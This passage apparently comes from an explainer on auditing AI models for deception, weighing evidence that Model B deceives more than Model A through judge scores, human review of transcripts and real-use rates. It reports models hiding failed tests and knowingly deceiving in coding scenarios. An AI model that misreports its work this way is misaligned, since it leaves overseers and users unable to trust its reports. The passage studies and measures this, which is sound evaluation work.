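| The judges respond to deception, not to honest mistakes | Scores rose in 41 of 50 edits that turned a true report into a lie, and in 9 of 50 that turned it into an honest mistake | Model B may simply make more mistakes |
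| More deceptive models get higher scores | A copy trained to hide failed tests scored 3.1 points above an honest copy | The trained liar is far more deceptive than either candidate |
| The difference would recur with new scenarios and runs | The difference is 0.8 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 1.3 | The interval applies only to these three judges |
| Awareness of the test doesn't explain the difference | It is 0.7 points in more realistic versions of the scenarios | Either model may have recognized those too |
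| The difference also appears in real use | People found deception in 4 of 500 real sessions with Model B and 2 of 500 with Model A | The numbers are too small to compare |

Checking whether honest mistakes explain the difference between the models takes little work. The developer has people read every transcript that scored 5 or more, without telling them which model produced it. They find knowing deception in 18 of Model B's 22 transcripts and 5 of Model A's 8. Honest mistakes therefore don't explain the difference, and the claim holds for coding scenarios like these.

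The evidence from real use doesn't yet show that Model B's users encounter more deception. If the true rates of deception are 0.8% and 0.4%, people would need to read about 5,800 sessions with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Until then, the developer can say that Model B deceived more in the audit, and can reasonably prefer Model A if the two are otherwise equal.
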